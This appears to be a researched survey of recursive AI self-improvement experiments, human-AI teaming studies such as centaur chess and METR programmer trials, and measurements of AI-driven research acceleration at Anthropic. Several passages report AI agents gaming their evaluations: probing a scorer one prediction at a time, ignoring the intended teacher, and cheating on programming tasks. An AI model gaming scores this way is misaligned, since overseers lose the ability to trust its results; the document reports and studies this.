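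Some experiments have tried to improve the computing systems that AI runs on. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and kernels, the small programs that multiply matrices. Google DeepMind said that one faster kernel cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, so AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of its own underlying models, but a three-month training run would finish less than a day sooner.

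Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built a much simpler loop for machine-learning engineering in 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as repeatedly editing one artefact and keeping each edit that improves a validation score, which measures performance on data held out from training. The loop is easy to run and check. However, it can't go through temporary dips like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best line of descent, because it discards any edit that lowers the score. It can improve the training program, but it doesn't get better at doing so because the agent that makes the edits doesn't change.

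The AI Scientist, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2026, automates more of a researcher's job. It generates an idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of three papers from an earlier version scored well enough with human reviewers to get into a workshop at a leading AI conference, and the developers withdrew that paper as planned. Workshops have lower acceptance standards than the main conference. Also, producing a paper about AI doesn't necessarily make the next AI Scientist better.

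Its automated reviewer also shows how hard it would be to close this loop. In a test for a later project, its verdicts matched conference decisions on 63 per cent of papers. Human reviewers often disagree too, but many of the verdicts a system learned from would be wrong. Srikanth and colleagues cite research in which judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts, though the advantage shrank once people carried the ideas out.

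### Anthropic's two tests

In June 2026, Anthropic published results from a test that it runs on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

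Anthropic warns that these multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and cautions against expecting real training runs to speed up as much. Comparing the models with each other, and with a person on the same task, is more informative. Knowing how far a person could get in a week would be even more so. Claude also doesn't change itself during the test. The rise from 3 to 52 came from new models, which Anthropic's people and AI systems had built together over the year.

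The other test gave agents a whole research project. Its full account is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, and Anthropic published a summary in April before citing the result again in June. The project asked how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, as people might one day have to do with superhuman AI. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

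(strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model could reach 80, recovering 23 per cent of the gap means reaching 64.6, and recovering 97 per cent means reaching 79.4.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings on a forum. They worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112, so the result is better evidence of low-cost research time than of skill per hour.

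Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without those hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the two researchers. The agents also performed worse when they were given a detailed workflow.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the problem the researchers chose was unusually well suited to automation because it has one objective measure of success. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics tasks and 47 per cent on coding. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The summary describes the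 idea they tried as the most effective method, but the full account identifies it as one that had recovered 78 per cent of the gap.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries, but they let the agents submit as often as they liked, so the agents could tune their methods to the test. The results on new tasks are therefore a better guide than the 97 per cent figure.

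Anthropic has since had Claude, working on its own, train models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and flattery. In both projects the agents improved other models, and neither project tested whether Claude became a better researcher as a result.

### Research agents that rewrite research agents

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, aims at research ability directly. An inner agent works on AI engineering problems, such as training a model to a target or improving an agent's harness. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. It grades each version by

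g(a) = the average, over all tasks, of the private score of the solution that agent a hands in

The inner agent sees only public scores while it works, so it can't optimize for the private ones. Every version gets the same dollar budget for each task, so a higher grade means more research for the same money.

In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by the commercial agent that Weco's engineers had spent two years developing. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, a subject not covered by the tasks used for selection. On a separate set of programming tasks, it cheated in 32 per cent of 38 cases, compared with 55 per cent for the first version. At one point the agent found and repaired a scoring script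 that crashed whenever a single test case failed, unlike Eurisko, whose most successful heuristic had taken advantage of the scoring.

The eight days depended on the two years, however, because Weco's human-built agent did the rewriting throughout. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which the best version from the first 50 steps did the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps and the human-built agent did the same job in three others. The discovered agent's runs reached an average final grade of 0.780, and the human-built agent's reached 0.782. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that difference was luck.

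Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, found clearer evidence that a program can become better at making improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine decides what to change using a fixed procedure that suits only coding. A hyperagent combines the code that does the task and the code that makes the changes in one program, so it can rewrite both. After 100 rounds, hyperagents agreed with conference decisions on 71 per cent of papers. A Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

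To separate skill at improving from skill at the task, Zhang and colleagues measured "improvement@k":

improvement@k = score of the best agent among k new ones − score of the agent they started from

Zhang and colleagues froze the improver, the program that makes the changes, during the measurement. They took improvers from earlier runs on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and gave them 50 attempts to produce a good grader of olympiad mathematics. The original improver typically produced no gain. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost none, while those from the hyperagent runs produced large gains. The hyperagent improvers had acquired methods that help with any task, such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't yet establish self-accelerating improvement, since the language model,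 the tasks and the scoring all stayed fixed.

*MetaRSI / RSI2*, by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports the longest test of an improved improver. Their system, MetaRSI-v1, can create training data, edit the harness and make limited changes to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. A scheduler decides which of these to do next, and after each full cycle another part of the system rewrites the scheduler's instructions. The model being improved fills every role, and the only outside help is the test used to mark its answers.

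The first cycle raised the average score of a fairly small open model by 10.9 points across four tests. Tan and colleagues then ran the original improver and a revised version separately, each starting from the same improved model with the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the revised version added 7.2. After five cycles, the total gain was 20.7 points with the original improver and 26.2 with the revised one.

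People chose the goals and the scoring in all of these experiments. The table compares the rest.

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Length of run | Did it become a better improver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools and working procedures | Language model, choice of parents | 80 rounds | Probably, within coding |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that users supplied | AlphaEvolve itself | Varied by problem | Not the aim |
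| Anthropic's research agents | Ways of training a small model | The agents | 800 agent-hours | Not tested |
| AIDE² | The inner research agent | Outer agent, both language models | 99 rewrites | No clear difference |
| Hyperagents | Task code and improvement code | Language model, choice of parents | 100 rounds | Yes, on one new task |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Data, harness, some weights, scheduling | Scoring, the part that revises the scheduler | 5 cycles | Yes, but each cycle gained less |

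### Why the gains level off

In MetaRSI-v1's fifth cycle, the revised improver added only 1.4 points and the original added 0.7. The revised improver got further overall, but its gains also dwindled.

Part of the explanation is that many early improvements can happen only once. In the *Hyperagents* experiment, the first agent scored zero at reviewing papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of its later progress came from learning to use the right one. AIDE² cut the text it sent to the model with each request by a factor of about 50 on two of its tests. That left far more of the budget for research, but there can't be much left to cut.

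Ord expected a system whose network stays the same to run out of useful changes to its harness, and AIDE²'s results may show this happening. The main run ended at 0.778, and the two groups of ignition runs, which used different agents to do the rewriting, averaged 0.780 and 0.782. If about 0.78 is the highest score this model can reach on these tasks within the budget, a better improver would reach it sooner but not exceed it, and we couldn't tell from the final scores which improver was better.

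Tan and colleagues argue more broadly that a closed loop is "an amplifier" and that new information has to come from outside it, for instance from a document, a measurement, a person or a test that marks answers right or wrong. A model that has never shown some piece of knowledge can't write reliable training examples of it. This explains why MetaRSI-v1 levelled off even though it could adjust the model's weights. The ceiling isn't necessarily low in every field. AlphaZero needed no outside information beyond the rules of its games, because the rules determined who had won each practice game, but most research has no comparable way to judge results.

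A test's maximum score limits how much improvement it can show. Tan and colleagues also ran the harness part of their loop on six leading models, whose average score on a test of computer work rose from 80.0 to 91.3 in three cycles, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The gains had to shrink eventually because so few failures were left. But the first cycle removed more than a third of the failures, the second 22 per cent of those remaining and the third only 12 per cent, so the loop was slowing even after allowing for the limit. The last failures may be the hardest ones, or they may come from mistakes in the questions, which such tests sometimes contain.

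Luck also matters more as real gains shrink. Scores vary from run to run, so a loop that keeps whatever scores highest will sometimes keep a change that does nothing or does harm. In AIDE², the next round then builds on that change.

Replacing the model with a better one raises the limit on improvement, as happened between the 3-fold and 52-fold results in Anthropic's speed test. But training a new leading model takes months, a great deal of compute and, so far, many people. The experiments have mostly automated the fast inner part of a longer loop that human-machine teams still run. *From AGI to ASI* expects frictions to eventually slow self-improvement, giving it an S-shaped curve, but says nobody knows at what point AI research as a whole will slow down.

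### What a test of compounding would need

Compounding requires each generation of improver to be better at producing the next. The *Hyperagents* measure is a good start. A researcher could freeze every generation of improver and compare them all as Liu and colleagues recommend, from the same starting system and with the same budget. If each improver produces larger gains than the one before, the ability to improve is growing. Using the same starting system keeps later improvers from looking worse just because they inherited a system with little room left to improve.

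MetaRSI-v1 passed one step of such a test, with 7.2 points against 4.9. From the third cycle on, each improver was working on a different system, so the widening gap between the totals may not be due to the improvers' skill alone. Liu and colleagues also point out that the cost of revising the improver came from a separate budget, which a company would have to pay for on top of the main one.

A fair comparison must account for computing as well as the number of attempts, because one improver may use far more computing on each attempt. The tasks should be new to every generation and hard enough that no agent scores near the maximum. As the ignition test suggests, experimenters should record the speed of improvement as well as the final score. An agent's own score is a poor substitute for these measurements. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026)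 describes, guides its search by the success of whole families of agents, and Liu and colleagues report that an agent with a high score can have unproductive descendants.

All this takes many runs. At AIDE²'s pace, a run of 50 steps takes about four days, so ten runs for each of five generations would take 200 days one after another, or four days if all 50 runs were done in parallel. Srikanth and colleagues already found six runs expensive. A test that included training a new language model in each generation would be much closer to the process Good had in mind, but would cost far more.

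A test could also compare machines alone with human-machine teams. Tan and colleagues designed MetaRSI-v1 so that a person can take over any of the decision-making roles, such as the scheduler, while the program still does the bulk work of producing data and trying out changes. These roles involve only a few decisions in each cycle, so a person wouldn't slow the loop much. They think an expert can often judge better than any current model whether a failure is worth a training run, and they expect people to hand over the roles as the system's record improves. In their own experiments, the model filled every role. Running the same five cycles with a person as scheduler would show whether human judgement delays the levelling off, and by how much.

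## Experiments with people and AI working together

Most experiments that compare people, machines and teams use simpler tasks than self-improvement, such as playing chess, sorting pictures or fixing software. They can still test an assumption behind the human-machine version of the singularity, which is that a team does better than people or machines alone and goes on doing so as the machines improve. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, distinguish this from a weaker claim with two formulas:

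augmentation = P(team) − P(person)

synergy = P(team) − the higher of P(person) and P(AI)

Augmentation is how much better a person and an AI perform together than the person does alone. Synergy is how much better they perform together than the better of the two does alone. If a person gets 60 per cent of answers right, the AI gets 90 per cent and the two together get 80 per cent, augmentation is 20 points and synergy is minus 10. Augmentation is enough to speed up research that people used to do alone. But if a company's teams have no synergy, the company could improve its AI at least as fast without the people. Recursive self-improvement by human-machine teams therefore depends on lasting synergy.

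### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, lost a match to Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a format he called "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a PC during the game. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. He also admitted that the games were far from perfect, because the clock left little time to consult the computer. No computer played alone in León, so the match couldn't show synergy.

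A "freestyle" tournament in 2005 came closer to a test, because people, computers and any combination of them could enter. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, competed with 16 and 32 processors, and both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that in the final they beat a grandmaster, who also had computers and a strong human colleague, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher than they were. Under the Elo formula, a player that far behind would normally expect about one draw in 160 games.

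Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or from the engines (chess programs), and divided the analysis between them. When one of them found something strong, they compared how different engines evaluated it. They had studied how each engine evaluated certain kinds of position, and they tried to work around the "horizon effect", in which a program misses anything just beyond the depth of its search. In the decisive game, they passed over a pawn move that almost every engine ranked first and chose a queen move that disrupted their opponent's plan.

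Kasparov concluded that a good process could make up for weak players and weak computers. The winners' account supports him, but they were weak only at unaided chess. Stephen had played hundreds of practice games with engines in the opening they used, so they were experts at the kind of chess the tournament required. A four-game final is also weak evidence of how much better they were.

The machines soon caught up. A team driven by Hydra won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in a qualifier with 112 participants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But human-computer teams, known as centaurs, took the leading places in the final that followed, so people could still add something to a machine that played better than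 they did, ten years after Deep Blue's victory. Nickel, in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, credited much of the teams' success to their opening preparation.

### What happened when the engines improved

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. In engine tournaments, people choose and tune the programs, which then play by themselves. Once engines took part, chess skill stopped predicting who would win. Having a particular engine didn't explain the results either, since rivals could easily get the same one. The results depended on skill at selecting, tuning and working with engines, which was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess ability.

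That is good evidence that people affected who won, but weaker evidence of synergy. When teams have equally good machines, the people determine the ranking, even if a machine working alone would beat every team.

Correspondence chess, in which players can spend days on a move and may use engines, shows how people and machines have worked together over a longer period. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to win by finding ideas that engines missed. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, and he found a rook move that led to a winning one. In 2017, he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new move that he called "human inspired and computer confirmed". Then engines based on neural networks arrived, and such chances almost disappeared. Edwards won the 32nd world championship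 with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. According to a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, 119 of the championship's 136 games were draws. Edwards adds that strong events now regularly end without a win.

He still hoped to outplay engines by slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. In one championship game, which was drawn, he had a four-step plan that depended on making his opponent push a certain pawn. Getting the pawn far enough for the second step took 37 moves. He believed he could force it further, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw by then.

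Draws don't prove that the people contributed nothing, because chess leaves little room for a difference to show when both sides defend almost perfectly. But a person who can overrule a much stronger engine has many chances to do harm and few to do good, a situation Ciancarini and Pareschi call an "asymmetric error channel". Suppose an engine finds the best move in 98 positions out of 100, and its human partner overrules it in ten. If the partner corrects both of the engine's mistakes but replaces three of its best moves with worse ones, the team finds the best move in only 97.

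The partner needs to know when to trust the engine, and a machine may be able to learn that too. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) simulated a team of Maia, a program that imitates human players, and Leela, a much stronger engine that learned by playing itself. The team had high potential for synergy in principle, so even a superhuman engine had weaknesses that humanlike play could cover. Shoresh then trained a network without chess expertise to recognise which partner had the advantage in a position, and it did better than an expert. Making such judgements had been Cramton and Stephen's main contribution.

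### Hundreds of experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

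Average augmentation was 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. Average synergy was −0.23, so on average the teams did worse than the better of their two members. Synergy averaged 0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments shows the pattern clearly, because the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for each task. The last column shows how well a team could have done if it had always known which member to trust, calculated on the assumption that people and AI made mistakes independently.

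| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Always trusting the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

On this assumption, both teams could have gained a lot, but only the bird-watchers achieved most of the possible gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

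This is discouraging for teams whose AI keeps improving. The experiments compare different tasks, not one task over time. But if the same pattern holds as an AI gets better, working together will go from helping to hurting at about the point where the AI overtakes the people on its team. Chess players delayed that change for years, probably because they studied the engines' weaknesses. Participants in a typical experiment had no chance to do this.

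The experiments also tested a narrow kind of teamwork, since in more than 95 per cent of the systems the AI offered an answer and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, as a research team would. Their average synergy was 0.22, but with so few experiments that could be due to chance. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options, with average synergy of 0.19 against −0.27. The difference is probably not due to chance, though the 0.19 on its own could be. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore hoped that generative AI would make better teams.

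So far, people working with generative AI have not, on average, outperformed the better of the two working alone. The same three researchers built a system of AI agents that finds new studies of generative AI and updates the analysis automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Augmentation averaged 0.53 and synergy −0.35. The synergy figure is worse than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and without the outliers it is −0.20.

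Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the others couldn't show whether there was synergy. The system also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to cover older models than people now use. Its most useful result for AI research is that teams with some division of labour had more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those teams may have differed in other ways.

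### Programmers with and without AI

AI research involves a lot of programming, so METR's trials with experienced programmers are more relevant here. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A virtual coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Listing the tasks first meant that nobody could seem more productive by splitting one job into several or by writing longer code.

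Tasks took the programmers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a 39 per cent saving, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38 per cent.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been from 2 to 39 per cent. It tested experts working on code they knew well with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. But the programmers were free to ignore the AI whenever they expected it not to help, so if they had judged this well, access to it should have slowed them very little. Like the people who read hotel reviews, they seem to have misjudged when to rely on the machine without noticing.

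In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task times by 18 per cent for the original group and 4 per cent for the new group. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some programmers refused to take part, probably in part because pay had been cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One told METR they avoided any job that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. For example, if a programmer has one such job and nine two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5 per cent, AI cuts the total time by about half, from 38 hours to about 19. If the programmer leaves out the big job, the measured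 saving is only 5 per cent.

Several other problems made the results harder to interpret. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data are only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent people from holding work back, but would be less like their real jobs.

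Both trials measured augmentation, since no AI did the tasks alone. METR's *Notes* provide some evidence of what people were adding. In March 2026, METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a standard automatic test, evidently because they applied standards that the test didn't cover.

### Choosing the next step in research

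People are supposed to have their greatest advantage in AI research when deciding what to try next. Anthropic looked for evidence in real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

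The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of November 2025, in 51 per cent of cases, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model of April 2026, in 64 per cent. All the models faced the same 129 moments, so the rise is a fair sign of progress, though it amounts to only about 17 more wins.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the 64 per cent doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than they do. Suppose two researchers each make a sound choice 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other. If we look only at the first one's mistakes, the second makes the better choice in at least 80 per cent of them. Even a researcher who was right only 60 per cent of the time would make the better choice in most of those cases.

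Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. With win rates of 64 per cent on detours and 20 per cent on strong moves, Mythos Preview would win more than half of all decisions only if over two-thirds of them were detours. If one in five was a detour, it would win about 29 per cent. This calculation is rough because it treats every decision as either a detour or a strong move, and many are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

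The judge also adds some uncertainty, because it had the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to estimate the outcome of the model's. This probably biased its judgments toward the model in the detours and toward the researcher in the other set.

Still, the two sets together suggest that a research team could have synergy. The model often had a better idea when the researcher was about to go wrong, but usually had a worse one when the researcher was right. A researcher who saw every suggestion and could tell the good ones from the bad would do better than the researcher or the model alone. Anthropic didn't test whether its researchers can tell them apart, and the hotel reviews and METR's first trial are reasons to doubt that they would do so well without practice.

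### A long stage

For any one kind of decision, teaming people with machines seems to be a temporary stage. People add to a machine's work while they can recognise its mistakes, and they add less as the mistakes become rarer and harder to spot. The stage can last a long time, as in chess, where it continued for about 20 years after a machine first beat the world champion in a match. AI research could go through it faster, because the machines are improving quickly and a new model may not have the weaknesses people learned to spot in the last one.

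People can also move to other work, as chess players did when they stopped choosing moves and started choosing and tuning engines. AI research offers many more such roles, including designing experiments and choosing problems, but machines may come to do each of these better too. Vinge's point that the machine side has more room to grow suggests that people would eventually have no role in which they improve the results.

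Setting goals may be an exception. People disagree about what AI should be like, whereas everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, and no experiment can show that a machine has chosen better for them. So people could keep setting goals for as long as they wanted. But research at a company whose staff only set goals would be almost machine-only.

Nobody has measured how synergy in AI research changes from one model to the next. Such a study would need to give the same research problems to human-AI teams and to AI alone, and repeat the comparison with each new model. People's reluctance to work without AI, which spoiled METR's second trial, would matter less here. Once the AI is better than the people, synergy is the team's score minus the AI's, so nobody has to work without AI to measure it.

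## What has been measured inside AI companies

The leading AI companies mostly have records of ordinary work, rather than trials in which some researchers have to work without AI. They know how much code their engineers add, how many experiments their researchers run, how much everyone uses AI agents and how well each new model scores. Unlike most experiments on human-machine teams, these records come from AI research, the work that arguments about self-improvement are about. But a company's staff, computers and methods change at the same time as its AI, so nobody can tell how the company would have done without AI. A company can also produce far more code and run far more experiments without improving its models much faster.

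### Anthropic's code and its staff's estimates

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

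The two figures are not quite consistent. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly everything. Engineers probably don't write more code by hand now than they did then. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes code that other programs generate automatically, and some lines that Claude wrote but Anthropic's system didn't credit to it. If people write no more than they did in 2024, Claude and other software write at least seven-eighths of the total.

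Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the additional code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the company would never have given anyone four years for that job, its gain was the fixes themselves, which may be worth much less than four years of an engineer's work.

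In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that their output was about four times as high with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which avoids the problem with the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in a similar, earlier survey that Anthropic cited in its February risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed out that people find it hard to give calibrated answers, which is a problem for the March poll too. Programmers in METR's own trial believed AI had sped them up, although it had slowed them down.

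In May 2026, Claude succeeded without corrections 76 per cent of the time on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

As Claude writes more code, human review has become the next limit on Anthropic's speed. Anthropic now also has Claude automatically review every proposed change. When the company ran this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on the claude.ai website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the test is good evidence that Claude adds something to human review. It doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers, because nobody reported how often Claude misses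 bugs that people catch.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR sent a team equivalent to two or three full-time staff to Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

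METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Much of the evidence comes from tests with clear answers, where AI tends to improve fastest.

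The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Estimates of acceleration can depend heavily on the starting date, as Epoch AI's public index shows. The best score rose from 147.1 in mid-April 2025 to 150.3 in early October, or about 7 points a year, and then to 158.6 by early March 2026, or about 20 points a year. Measured this way, the rate roughly tripled. But the best score was 144.6 at the end of March 2025, about two weeks before the starting date. Starting there makes the earlier rate 11 points a year, so the rate slightly less than doubled. METR's estimate is steadier because it uses a much longer baseline, but its range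 is still wide.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the internal models makes that explanation hard to defend, and raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The data could still fit both a jump and a faster rate. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In that case, the jump would be a one-off gain and only the faster rate afterwards would be a lasting acceleration.

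When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores misleading. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

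METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

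Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still state its conclusions freely, and it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR deserves some trust because it is independent, saw the data and took no money. But the index, which outsiders can examine, shows only that progress sped up, and the claim that AI caused the speedup rests almost entirely on the redacted evidence.

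The exact size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It requires capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI research as a plausible cause. The company has told potential investors that it may meet this threshold imminently. The index alone can't show whether it already has, because the estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

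### From twice the progress to ten times the research speed

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the additional progress has to come from algorithms. Suppose progress used to be 3 units a year, 2 from algorithms and 1 from compute. If the total doubles to 6, algorithms must contribute 5, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the two had contributed equally, the multiple would be 3. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share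 of it.

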